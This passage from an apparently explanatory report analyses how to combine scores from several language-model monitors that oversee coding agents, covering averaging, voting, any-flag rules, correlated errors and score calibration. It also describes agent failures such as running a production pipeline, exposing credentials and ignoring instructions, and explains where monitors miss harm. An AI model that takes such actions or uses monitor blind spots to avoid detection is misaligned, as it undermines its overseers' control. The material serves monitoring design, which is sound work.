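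A rough calculation shows why the any-match rule works so well here. At one false match in 10,000, one of the fingerprint programs missed 1.9 per cent of genuine matches on the right index finger, and one of the face programs missed 28 per cent. Face and fingerprint scores are almost independent, so both programs should miss the same person only about 0.5 per cent of the time. That is 72 per cent fewer misses than with the fingerprint alone, before a small loss from making both thresholds stricter to keep the overall false-match rate at one in 10,000. The likelihood-ratio rule, which uses the scores themselves, cut misses by 64 to 85 per cent when it combined a finger with a face, so there was little room for it to improve on the any-match rule.

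This result is stronger evidence for well-set thresholds than for voting, because the any-match rule used thresholds calibrated on impostors, while the raw sum was uncalibrated. When the scores came from the same program and had similar distributions, the choice of rule hardly mattered.

All of these studies combined specialised pattern recognisers with finely graded outputs. A language model that rates actions in whole numbers from 1 to 10 may behave differently, so the studies' error rates are a poor guide to those of a company's own monitors. The reasons one rule beats another carry over better.

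### Heavy tails and broken monitors

In *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems* (2003), Kittler and Alkoot tried to explain why some experiments favoured sums and others favoured majority votes. They assumed two classes and equally good classifiers whose errors, given the true class, are independent and follow the same distribution. They proved that under these conditions the sum always beats the vote if the errors are normal. If the distribution has heavy tails, the vote may win, as it did for large panels with Laplace scores.

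The tails of the error distribution affect whether averaging beats voting. Suppose that each of three classifiers gives a score on the wrong side of the threshold 31 per cent of the time. A majority vote is then wrong about 23 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors, because it depends only on how often each classifier is wrong. If the errors are normal, the average is wrong only 19 per cent of the time. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, the tails are so heavy that the average of three errors varies exactly as much as a single error. The average is then wrong 31 per cent of the time, as often as one classifier, while the vote is still wrong 23 per cent of the time.

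Scores on a scale from 1 to 10 can't have tails like that, since no error can exceed 9 points. But a monitor whose score is occasionally far off causes a milder version of the same problem. In the session where a coding agent ran the production pipeline, Sonnet 4.6's rating of 2 helped pull the mean of the seven ratings down to 5.57, while their median was 6.

The damage can be much worse when harm is rare and the permitted false-alarm rate is low. With the same three normal monitors, averaging catches 28 per cent of harmful actions and the majority rule catches 20 per cent, both at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Suppose one monitor then develops a fault and gives a score of 10 to a random 2 per cent of actions. The other scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a single 10 takes the average over its threshold almost regardless of the other two. The false-alarm rate of averaging rises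 to about 3 per cent. Under the majority rule, the faulty monitor has only one vote, so the rate rises to about 1.2 per cent.

If the company now raises the thresholds to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1 per cent, the majority rule catches 18 per cent of harmful actions. Averaging catches only 2 per cent, because the pooled threshold has to be so high that practically no action can reach it without a faulty 10. Each faulty 10 also triggers an alarm under the any-flag rule, so the company can't get that rule's false-alarm rate below 2 per cent unless it raises the faulty monitor's threshold above 10, which in effect switches the monitor off.

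A majority vote among three monitors can tolerate one broken monitor but not two, and even one changes the rule. If the broken monitor flags everything, a flag from either of the others triggers a response, and if it flags nothing, both of the others must flag the action. Averaging copes better with a monitor that gives every action the same score, because this adds the same amount to every mean and leaves the ranking unchanged. The company only needs to adjust the threshold on the mean.

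The company can also limit the damage without voting by capping every score at 3 before averaging, so that a faulty 10 counts as a 3. With the fault still present and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the capped average catches about 23 per cent of harmful actions, compared with 18 per cent for the majority rule. The cap discards only the part of a score above 3, which is much less than a vote discards.

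A monitor can also be weak without being broken. In *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, Alkoot and Kittler simulated pairs of classifiers. In one pair, both gave the correct class a probability of 0.7 before the researchers added noise. In another, one gave 0.9 and the other 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The average worked about equally well with both pairs, but the vote did worse with the unequal one. An average can use the stronger classifier's greater confidence, while a vote counts both classifiers equally. The result would be less tidy in practice, because the researchers chose the pairs to have equal averages. Two voters can also tie, so the result may not apply fully to larger panels.

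### When only one monitor recognises the harm

Chen and Cheng (2001), in *An asymptotic analysis of some expert fusion methods*, found that with a large number of classifiers, the average can make a different decision from the median and the majority vote if the distribution of scores isn't symmetric. For example, if 60 per cent of a large panel gives an action a 4 and 40 per cent gives it a 10, the median is 4 and the mean is 6.4. With a threshold of 5, averaging flags the action and the majority vote lets it pass.

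In the most extreme case, only one monitor detects the harm. Suppose that ten independent monitors give harmless actions normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A harmful action raises just one monitor's score, by 4 standard deviations, perhaps because only that monitor has information that a certain address belongs to an outside server. That monitor may be a different one for each kind of harm, so the company can't rely on one alone. The permitted false-alarm rate is 1 per cent.

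The sum of ten harmless scores has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so the threshold for the sum is 2.33 × 3.16, or 7.36. A harmful action raises the expected sum from 0 to only 4, which is 3.36, or 1.06 standard deviations, below the threshold. Averaging therefore catches about 14 per cent of harmful actions, because the noise from the other nine monitors outweighs the specialist's strong evidence.

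Under the any-flag rule, each monitor may raise false alarms on about 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, so its local threshold is 3.09. The specialist's score is centred on 4 and exceeds that threshold about 82 per cent of the time. If the company knew in advance which monitor to trust for each action, it could use that one alone with a threshold of 2.33 and catch 95 per cent, which is only 13 percentage points more.

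No rule could do much better than any-flag here. If each monitor is equally likely to be the specialist, the likelihood ratio is the average of exp(4sᵢ − 8) over the ten scores. The exponential grows so quickly that the highest score usually accounts for nearly all of this average, and any-flag also depends on the highest score.

The majority rule is the worst choice, catching only about 3 per cent. It needs six flags out of ten, so even when the one excellent monitor flags, five more flags have to come by chance. Whether votes beat averages depends on the voting rule, since in this example one rule does far better than the average and another does far worse.

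Whether averaging beats voting depends on how the increase in suspicion from a harmful action is divided among the monitors. In every row of the next table, a harmful action adds the same total to the ten scores.

| Effect of a harmful action | Averaging | Majority (6 of 10) | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score rises by 4 | 14% | 3% | 82% |
| Two scores rise by 2 | 14% | 6% | 26% |
| Five scores rise by 0.8 | 14% | 10% | 6% |
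| All ten scores rise by 0.4 | 14% | 10% | 4% |

Averaging catches 14 per cent in every row because it depends only on the total. The any-flag rule works very well when the evidence is concentrated in one monitor, but poorly when it is spread thinly across several.

A specialist monitor's high score on a single action looks the same as a faulty monitor's, so a company can only tell the two apart by their records over many actions. A specialist's high scores are mostly right, while a faulty monitor scores harmless actions high as often as harmful ones. Without those records, the company can only guess whether to use the any-flag rule or a majority vote.

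### Averages, maxima and mixtures

Outlier detection, the search for unusual data points without labelled examples, involves the same choice when several detectors score each point. In their chapter *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles*, Aggarwal and Sathe describe the choice of combining rule as crucial to the results and analyse it as a trade-off between variance and bias.

Variance is the part of a detector's error that comes from chance, such as which sample of the data it used. Averaging reduces variance because chance errors partly cancel. Bias is the part that would remain however often one repeated the process. If an unusual point stands out in only a few of its features, every detector that doesn't use those features will rate it too low. Averaging more of these detectors doesn't help, because their errors are all in the same direction. Taking the maximum can help, because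 it keeps the score of a detector that rated the point high. But the maximum also picks up the largest chance error, which grows as the detectors get noisier. The ten-monitor example is an extreme case of bias, because nine of the monitors always underrate the harmful action.

Mixed rules split the panel into groups to get some of both benefits. One rule averages the scores within each group and then takes the highest group average. The other takes the highest score within each group and then averages those. In outlier detection, where the detectors are often interchangeable, the groups can be random. A company with several monitors can choose the groups deliberately.

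Suppose nine monitors form three groups, one watching network traffic, one file changes and one messages. The monitors are independent, with normally distributed scores as before, and the false-alarm rate is again 1 per cent. A harmful action raises three of the nine scores by 2 standard deviations each, and the catch rate depends heavily on which three.

| Rule | All three in one group | One in each group |
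|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 37% | 37% |
| Any-flag | 38% | 38% |
| Average within groups, then maximum | 78% | 17% |
| Maximum within groups, then average | 19% | 64% |

If the network monitors all detect the same suspicious connection, averaging their scores reduces noise, and then taking the maximum across groups prevents the other six monitors from diluting the result. This catches twice as many harmful actions as either simple rule. Taking the maximum within each group and then averaging across groups works when the harm leaves a trace in all three areas but only one monitor in each area can detect it.

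A mixed rule with the wrong grouping catches about half as many harmful actions as a plain average. To use a mixed rule safely, a company needs examples of harmful actions that show which monitors tend to detect the same things. Without such examples, it could group the monitors by what they watch and average within each group, assuming that monitors with the same evidence will usually detect the same harm.

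## How can scores from different monitors be made comparable?

The worked comparisons of averaging and voting mostly assumed that a point on one monitor's scale means the same as a point on another's. Real monitors differ in how harsh they are, how much of the scale they use and which actions they score a 7, so a raw average of their scores can be misleading.

Suppose three monitors score actions from 1 to 10. On harmless actions, the first monitor's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. For each of the other two, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

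| Action | Scores | Mean score | Standard deviations above each monitor's mean | Mean of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| E | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 |

D has the higher raw average, although only one monitor scores it as unusual and two score E as equally unusual. The first monitor gives an unusual action four extra points and each of the others gives it only one, so the first monitor affects the average most, whether or not it is the best.

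In the earlier example, averaging three independent monitors caught 28 per cent of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Multiplying one monitor's scores by four doesn't change how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones, but the raw average then catches only 18 per cent, the same as an average of two monitors. If that monitor's scores are also random, the raw average catches 3 per cent. Dividing each monitor's scores by their standard deviation before averaging raises this to 12 per cent.

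Harshness alone does less damage, because adding two points to all of one monitor's scores doesn't change the ranking. But it does matter when a score is missing. If the first monitor in the table times out on a harmless action that it would have given a 4, the mean falls from 2.67 to 2, and the action looks safer only because the harshest monitor didn't score it.

### How much language models differ as judges

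In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most generous model gave 30 points more than the human graders, and the harshest gave 189 points fewer. Yet every model's correlation with the human grades was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure harshness, so a company that chooses its monitors by correlation alone won't notice these differences.

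Updating a model can also change its scoring scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86 per cent of the time. A company could run the same check on a fixed set of agent sessions whenever it updates a monitor.

In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), Margalit, Avram and colleagues found similar differences in generosity among 12 models that rated answers from 1 to 10. Models may also use very little of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the better of two answers nearly always gets a high rating, often above 8, and the worse one gets only a slightly lower rating. A monitor that scores this way has little influence on a raw average, even if it ranks actions correctly.

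### Apollo Research's test of 16 models

Apollo Research's study of coding-agent monitors, which included the session with the production pipeline, compared 16 models on 2,904 sessions. The researchers took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each one. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and broader safety and security problems. The researchers gave each monitor the whole session and the type of failure to grade, but no information about what the language model had inserted or where.

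The researchers preferred scores to flags partly because scores let users choose their own thresholds. Scores also give a finer ordering, which helps people who review large batches of finished sessions find the worst ones. If developers later train a model to be a better monitor, scores give it more detailed feedback, and the developers can change the threshold without retraining the model.

The model families scored violations differently. Claude models often identified a violation but gave it a low score, especially when the work looked local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did this less often and scored the same sessions higher, though on average still no higher than the reference ratings. The Gemini models varied more: Gemini 2.5 Flash often scored violations as severely as a production incident regardless of context, while Gemini 3.5 Flash often graded how well the agent had completed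 its task instead of looking for violations.

In one session, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference rating was 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the session a 1, Sonnet 4.6 a 2, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 a 3, GPT-5.4 a 5, GPT-5.5 a 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano an 8. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave a 7 to the production pipeline session, where the reference rating was 8. Judging by these two sessions, a 7 from Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger evidence of serious harm than a 7 from GPT-5.5, which gave the harmless token the same score. But two sessions are too few to rely on, and GPT-5.5 came closest to the reference ratings across the whole data set.

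The researchers used two measures of quality. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when a monitor puts the sessions in the same order as the reference ratings. The mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between a monitor's score and the reference rating. Among single models, Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation (0.90) and GPT-5.5 had the lowest error (0.90 points). Averaging these two models' scores gave a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85 points. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the average raised the correlation to 0.92, while adding Gemini 2.5 Pro in its place reduced the error to 0.82 points.

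Even a single model's scores were more reliable for some types of failure than for others. Its rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between types, and its error by up to about 0.9 points. Nearly every model was best at grading deletions, and most were worst at grading ignored instructions. A company with enough examples should therefore check each monitor's scale separately for each type of harm.

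### Why different models beat repeated runs

Averaging several models' scores consistently worked better than running one model several times. To see why, suppose that the bias a model repeats on every run has variance b², and the noise that changes between runs has variance v. Averaging m runs of one model leaves an error variance of

b² + v/m,

while averaging m equally good models with independent errors leaves

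(b² + v)/m.

If b² is 0.8 and v is 0.2, three runs of one model reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.87, while three different models reduce it to 0.33. In Apollo's study, repeated runs mainly helped the smaller models, whose scores varied more between runs. Even for those, a second call to a different model was almost always more useful than a repeat run.

Combining models from the same family helps less because they make similar errors. The researchers subtracted each model's score from the reference rating and measured how closely these differences correlated across models. The correlation was as high as 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If two models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of r, averaging their scores leaves (1 + r)/2 of the error variance. That is half if r is 0 but 89 per cent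 if r is 0.78, so two such monitors are equivalent to barely more than one independent monitor. The best pairs and trios all combined models from different companies.

These results are limited by their reference ratings, which came from a pipeline of language models, so a monitor did well if its ratings matched those of other models. The researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their judgement in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand, but it could still share biases with the monitors. Artificial failures may also be easier or harder to grade than real ones, and only 45 sessions had a reference rating of 10.

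The researchers also chose the best ensembles on the same data they used to test them. Sixteen models can form 560 trios, so some of the winning trio's small advantage is probably luck. The study didn't compare averaging with voting or measure catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it is stronger evidence for mixing model families than for choosing averaging over voting.

### Standardising scores

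The simplest way to make scores comparable is to measure how far each one is above the monitor's usual score. A company has every monitor score a sample of harmless actions and calculates the mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each monitor. It then replaces each new score sᵢ with

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

and averages these z-scores, as in the last column of the table of actions D and E.

Jain, Nandakumar and Ross (2005), in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, compared ways of rescaling scores from face, fingerprint and hand-shape recognition for 100 people. Three methods worked best when the rescaled scores were simply added: z-scores, min–max scaling (which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1) and a tanh-based method, which compresses extreme scores. Outliers could distort the first two, so the researchers recommended a robust method like tanh.

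Outliers can distort z-scores. For the monitor that wrongly gives a 10 to 2 per cent of actions, the faulty 10s raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.7. Standardising then shrinks the monitor's ordinary, useful scores to 58 per cent of their proper size, while a faulty 10 still becomes a z-score of 5.7. The company can avoid the shrinking by using the median and the range of the middle half of the scores instead of the mean and standard deviation, but it still needs to cap the 10s.

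Standardising doesn't account for differences in skill, so a monitor that guesses has as much influence as an excellent one. Weighting the z-scores by skill would correct this, but estimating the weights requires examples of harmful actions.

Z-scores can also be misleading when a monitor uses only a few values. Suppose a monitor gives 97 per cent of harmless actions a 1 and the other 3 per cent a 2. Its standard deviation is only 0.17, so a 2 has a z-score of 5.7. If the scores were normally distributed, fewer than one in 100 million harmless actions would score this high, but this monitor gives that score to three in every 100.

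### Ranking scores among harmless actions

A company can avoid this problem by replacing each score with its p-value, which is the share of harmless actions that the monitor scores at least that high. In the example above, a 2 has a p-value of 0.03. If a harsher monitor gives 3 per cent of harmless actions an 8 or more, its 8 has the same p-value, so the two scores are equally unusual among harmless actions. Many actions may still tie, though, because p-values don't make coarse scores finer.

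This method needs many harmless actions, which are easy to collect, and no examples of harm. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about one harmful action. The sample has to be large because the smallest p-values matter most. With 1,000 harmless actions, the company can't tell a score that occurs once in 2,000 from one that occurs once in 20,000.

Matching ranks can work poorly with a small sample, as Sunkavalli's results show. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human grades to adjust each model's scores in three ways, then tested the adjustments on other essays. The typical error was 191 points with no adjustment, 160 after correcting the average harshness, and 154 after correcting the spread as well, though the difference between the last two is within the uncertainty. Matching the ranks of the model's scores to the ranks of the human grades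 reduced the error only to 178, because the method fitted chance features of the sample. Standardising by correcting the average and spread is therefore safer with about a hundred examples, while ranking becomes attractive with thousands.

### Averaging p-values

A low p-value means an unusually high score, so an averaging rule can pick the actions with the lowest mean p-value. With a single monitor, a cut-off of 0.01 gives false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless actions. Choosing a cut-off for the mean of several p-values is harder, because the false-alarm rate also depends on how often the monitors give high scores to the same harmless actions.

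Rüschendorf showed, and Meng later rediscovered, that twice the mean of several p-values is a valid p-value, however the p-values depend on each other. If a company selects every action with a mean p-value of at most 0.005, its false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed 1 per cent. Vovk and Wang build on this older result in *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012).

Suppose a rule picks actions whose mean p-value across the monitors is at or below a cut-off, and it picks a share α of harmless actions. Each monitor's p-values for those harmless actions must average at least α/2, because even the lowest share α of its p-values would run evenly from 0 to α. The mean p-values of those actions must therefore also average at least α/2. None of them is above the cut-off, so α can be at most twice the cut-off.

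No factor smaller than 2 is always safe. Suppose that whenever one of two monitors has a p-value below 0.01, the other does too, and the two add up to 0.01, as 0.002 and 0.008 do. Their mean is then exactly 0.005 on 1 per cent of harmless actions.

This protection against the worst case makes the cut-off much stricter than necessary if the monitors are independent. The chance that three independent p-values add up to x or less is x³/6, for x up to 1. This chance is 0.01 when the sum is 0.39, or the mean is 0.13. The guaranteed cut-off of 0.005 for the mean is 26 times stricter. In *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), Chen, Liu and colleagues call this ratio the "price for validity".

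With the three normal monitors from before, a cut-off of 0.13 catches about 24 per cent of harmful actions, slightly less than averaging the scores themselves. A cut-off of 0.005 catches only about 6 in 10,000, because an action is flagged only if its three p-values add up to no more than 0.015.

Vovk and Wang also give guaranteed cut-offs for votes. Three times the smallest of three p-values is a valid p-value, and so is one and a half times the middle one. The next table shows how many harmful actions each guaranteed rule catches when the three monitors are independent and when they always give identical scores.

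| Rule | Cut-off | Independent monitors | Identical monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | Smallest p-value ≤ 0.0033 | 12% | 4% |
| Majority | Middle p-value ≤ 0.0067 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Averaging | Mean p-value ≤ 0.005 | 0.06% | 6% |

When the monitors are independent, the guarantee takes almost no detection power from the any-flag rule, because that rule's false-alarm rate is already close to its worst case. Vovk and Wang's simulations likewise favour the smallest p-value for nearly independent tests and the mean for heavily overlapping ones. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes how averaging can recover some of the lost power by drawing the cut-off at random. For a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the cut-off would fall anywhere from 0 to 0.02. Two actions with identical scores could then get different decisions, which would be hard to justify to anyone affected.

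Most companies don't need this guarantee. If all the monitors have scored the same large sample of harmless actions, a company can set its cut-off at the mean p-value that only 1 per cent of those actions fall below. This cut-off already reflects how the monitors' errors overlap. The factor of 2 is useful mainly when each monitor has been tested on a different sample, so nobody knows how much their errors overlap.

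### Turning scores into probabilities

With enough examples of both harmful and harmless actions, a company can estimate the probability of harm for each score. One method is isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall as the score increases. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses it to calibrate each language-model judge separately before combining the scores, because some judges consistently score higher or lower than people do.

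These probabilities depend on how common harm is in the examples. Suppose half the examples are harmful, and 90 per cent of the actions with a score of 8 are harmful. The odds of harm at that score are 9 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in the examples overall, so a score of 8 multiplies the odds by 9. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful in practice, the probability of harm at a score of 8 is about 0.09 per cent. Without this correction, almost every alarm would look far more serious than it is.

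### Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities

Once every monitor gives a probability p, the company can average the probabilities or their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares these two rules with adding the log-odds, using reports of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, averaging the log-odds gives 0.57 and adding the log-odds gives 0.63.

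Averaging probabilities is correct if only one of the monitors' reports applies and we don't know which, as when two monitors interpret an ambiguous command differently. Averaging log-odds is correct if both reports repeat the same evidence. Adding log-odds is correct if the monitors have independent evidence and each started from a probability of one half. If they started from some other base rate, each report includes it and adding n reports counts it n times, so the company must subtract the log-odds of the base rate n − 1 times.

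The choice matters most when harm is rare. In the next example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, or 0.01 per cent.

| Action | Monitors' probabilities | Mean probability | From averaged log-odds | From independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 16.7% | 0.2% | 50% |
| G | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

For action F, the first monitor multiplies the odds of harm by about 10,000, and the other two add no evidence because they report the base rate. For action G, each monitor multiplies the odds by about 100. If the monitors' evidence is independent, the odds for G rise by a factor of about a million, so G is much more likely to be harmful than F. Averaging the probabilities wrongly ranks F above G because a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent hardly changes the mean.

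Averaging the monitors' log-odds ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are far too low. Adding the log-odds and correcting for the base rate gives the right probabilities. The ranking stays the same, because this only multiplies every average by the number of monitors and subtracts a constant. A company that sets its pooled threshold from the false-alarm rate needs only the ranking, so it can use the simple average.

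*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that averaging log-odds gives very low probabilities a lot of weight, while averaging probabilities does not. This is useful if the low probabilities are well founded, but a monitor that doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm may report one in a billion when it should report the base rate, and this could cancel strong evidence from the others. A probability of zero has a log-odds of minus infinity, so it overrides every other monitor's score, just as a zero did in the product rule for handwritten digits. The company should therefore set a minimum for each monitor's probability, not far below the base rate.

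Averaging probabilities can work well when monitors are overconfident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites findings that an average of probabilities is usually not extreme enough, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that this can offset forecasters' overconfidence. Calibrating the monitors' scores well before averaging removes most of this advantage.

### Biases that all the monitors share

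None of these methods corrects a bias that all the monitors share. If every monitor gives long, well-formatted sessions a lower score, the monitors will agree, and rescaling each monitor's scores separately won't reveal the mistake. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove in a simple model that no number of ordinary scores can show whether judges agree because of quality or because of something irrelevant.

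One method is to change an irrelevant feature, such as formatting or length, have the same judges score both versions, and then reduce the influence of the patterns of scores that shift most. A company could apply this to its monitors by rewording an agent's explanation while leaving its commands unchanged.

Shin and Sala compared their method with plain averages and majority votes on 12 data sets, using panels of 11 or 20 small models. The average and the vote each had the lower error on three of the six data sets with numerical scores. The average was more accurate on five of the six with two possible answers. Their method beat both on all 12. For restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, its error was 0.51, compared with 1.09 for the average and 1.02 for the vote, so correcting the scores reduced the error far more than switching from averaging to voting did.

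### When the median replaces the mean

Some researchers deal with differences in harshness by taking the median. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses the median of its three judges' scores to limit the influence of one unusually high or low score. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models conduct legal consultations, also uses the median of three judges. Zhang, Shi and colleagues calculated how much their results would change with the mean instead.

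The comparison covers 168,383 sets of three scores between 0 and 1. For the measure of whether a model's memo resolved the important legal issues, switching to the mean changed the score by 0.066 on average, and 51 per cent of the scores changed by more than 0.05. The main measure of legal reasoning changed by 0.038 on average, which is more than the 0.016 gap between the top two models on that measure. However, these are changes in individual consultations, and many would cancel out over hundreds of cases, so the ranking of models might change much less.

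The two rules differ most when two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0, which makes the median 1 and the mean 0.67. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because each judge is deciding whether a memo meets specific requirements, and none of them gave a verdict of 0.67. This makes sense for grading a memo, but the mean is more useful to a company deciding which actions to audit, because it distinguishes an action that two monitors find suspicious from one that all three do. The comparison can't show which rule is more accurate, since it measures only how far apart their results are.

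When some monitors are consistently harsher than others, the median can also depend mostly on one monitor. Suppose three monitors' scores average 2, 5 and 8 on harmless actions, each with an independent standard deviation of 1. The median is then the middle monitor's score on about 97 per cent of those actions, so the company makes little use of the other two monitors it pays for. To get the median's protection against a faulty monitor, the company should standardise the scores first, so that any of the three can supply the median.

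## What do correlated errors do to averages and votes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. Most of the worked examples so far assumed instead that monitors make mistakes independently, so that when one is wrong, another usually gives a correct score. When monitors share mistakes, averaging cancels less of the error, a majority can be wrong together, and three flags may be hardly more evidence than one.

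### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785. It applies when an odd number of people vote independently between a right answer and a wrong one, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right the more people vote, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 90 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 99 per cent.

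Monitors aren't necessarily independent just because they can't see each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate still make correlated errors if something influences them all, such as common evidence or a common way of thinking. Monitors usually share both, since they read the same record of the agent's actions and their developers trained them on similar text.

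*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how shared evidence changes Condorcet's jury theorem. In the model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, which can mislead even an ideal reader. Adding jurors corrects mistakes in reading the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

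Suppose an agent's transcript points to the right answer for 90 per cent of actions, and each monitor interprets the transcript correctly 80 per cent of the time. A single monitor is right about 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8, plus 0.1 × 0.2 for the cases where it misreads a misleading transcript and so reaches the right answer). A majority vote of eleven monitors is right 89 per cent of the time, and adding more monitors cannot raise this above 90 per cent. Eleven independent monitors that were each right 74 per cent of the time would reach 96 per cent.

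Dietrich and List also proved that a unanimous verdict from a very large jury may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same limit applies to monitors, and it is severe when harm is rare. If the transcript is misleading for 1 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones, a unanimous flag from an unlimited panel multiplies the odds of harm by only 99. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an action that every monitor flags has only about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful.

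### How many independent monitors a panel is worth

The cost of correlation is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose that n monitors' errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The mean of m independent monitors has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors, which is how many independent monitors would be worth as much as the correlated ones:

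n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, because averaging can't shrink the error that all the monitors share, which has variance rσ².

The next table applies the formula to the normal monitors from the earlier examples, whose scores are one standard deviation higher on harmful actions. Each cell gives the effective number, followed by the share of harmful actions that averaging catches at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

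| Error correlation | Three monitors | Nine monitors | Unlimited monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (28%) | 9 (75%) | no limit (100%) |
| 0.1 | 2.5 (23%) | 5 (46%) | 10 (80%) |
| 0.3 | 1.9 (17%) | 2.6 (24%) | 3.3 (31%) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (14%) | 1.8 (16%) | 2 (18%) |
| 0.8 | 1.2 (11%) | 1.2 (11%) | 1.25 (11%) |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the catch rate of three monitors, from 28 to 14 per cent. Going from three monitors to nine then adds only about 3 percentage points, compared with 47 if the monitors are independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the catch rate of nine monitors from 75 to 46 per cent.

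### Averaging loses most

Correlation affects the three rules differently. In the next table, the same three monitors have an error correlation of 0.5 on both harmful and harmless actions. The catch rates are again for an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, at which one monitor alone catches 9 per cent of harmful actions. The last column shows the false-alarm rate a company would get if it had calculated its thresholds assuming the monitors were independent.

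| Rule | Catch rate, independent | Catch rate, correlation 0.5 | False alarms with the wrong thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 14% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 20% | 12% | 3.3% |
| Any-flag | 12% | 11% | 0.9% |

Averaging is still the best rule for these monitors, because they are equally skilled and equally correlated. But its lead over the any-flag rule falls from 16 percentage points to about 3, because averaging gained the most from errors cancelling out, and correlated errors cancel less. The choice of rule matters less as the monitors become more alike. If the correlation were 1, the three monitors would always give the same score, and all three rules would catch 9 per cent.

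The last column matters more in practice. If a company tested each monitor separately and assumed their errors were independent, averaging would produce five times as many false alarms as the company planned for. Setting the threshold on harmless actions that all the monitors have scored, as described earlier, avoids this.

### Shared false alarms and shared misses

Of the three rules, only the any-flag rule produced fewer false alarms than expected. It raises a false alarm whenever at least one monitor does, so false alarms that fall on the same action count only once. The three monitors each had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which gave an overall rate of 14.3 per cent when they were independent, but the overall rate is only 5 per cent if their false alarms all fall on the same actions.

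Adding monitors helps less when they miss the same harmful actions. If three monitors each catch 60 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three miss only 6.4 per cent, so the any-flag rule catches 93.6 per cent. If all three miss the same actions, the rule catches only 60 per cent, because the second and third monitors catch nothing the first one missed.

An any-flag rule therefore works best with monitors that raise false alarms on the same harmless actions but miss different harmful ones. In this example, such monitors would catch 93.6 per cent of harmful actions and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless ones. With the opposite pattern, the same three monitors would catch 60 per cent and raise false alarms on 14.3 per cent. A single correlation calculated over all actions can't distinguish these two panels, so a company should measure the overlap separately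 on harmless and harmful actions.

Shared false alarms have the opposite effect on a majority vote and raise its false-alarm rate, because much of its protection comes from the monitors' independence. A majority vote needs two false flags on the same action, so its rate with these monitors is only 0.7 per cent if their errors are independent. The rate rises to 2.7 per cent if their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and to 5 per cent if all their false alarms coincide.

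### When adding voters makes a majority worse

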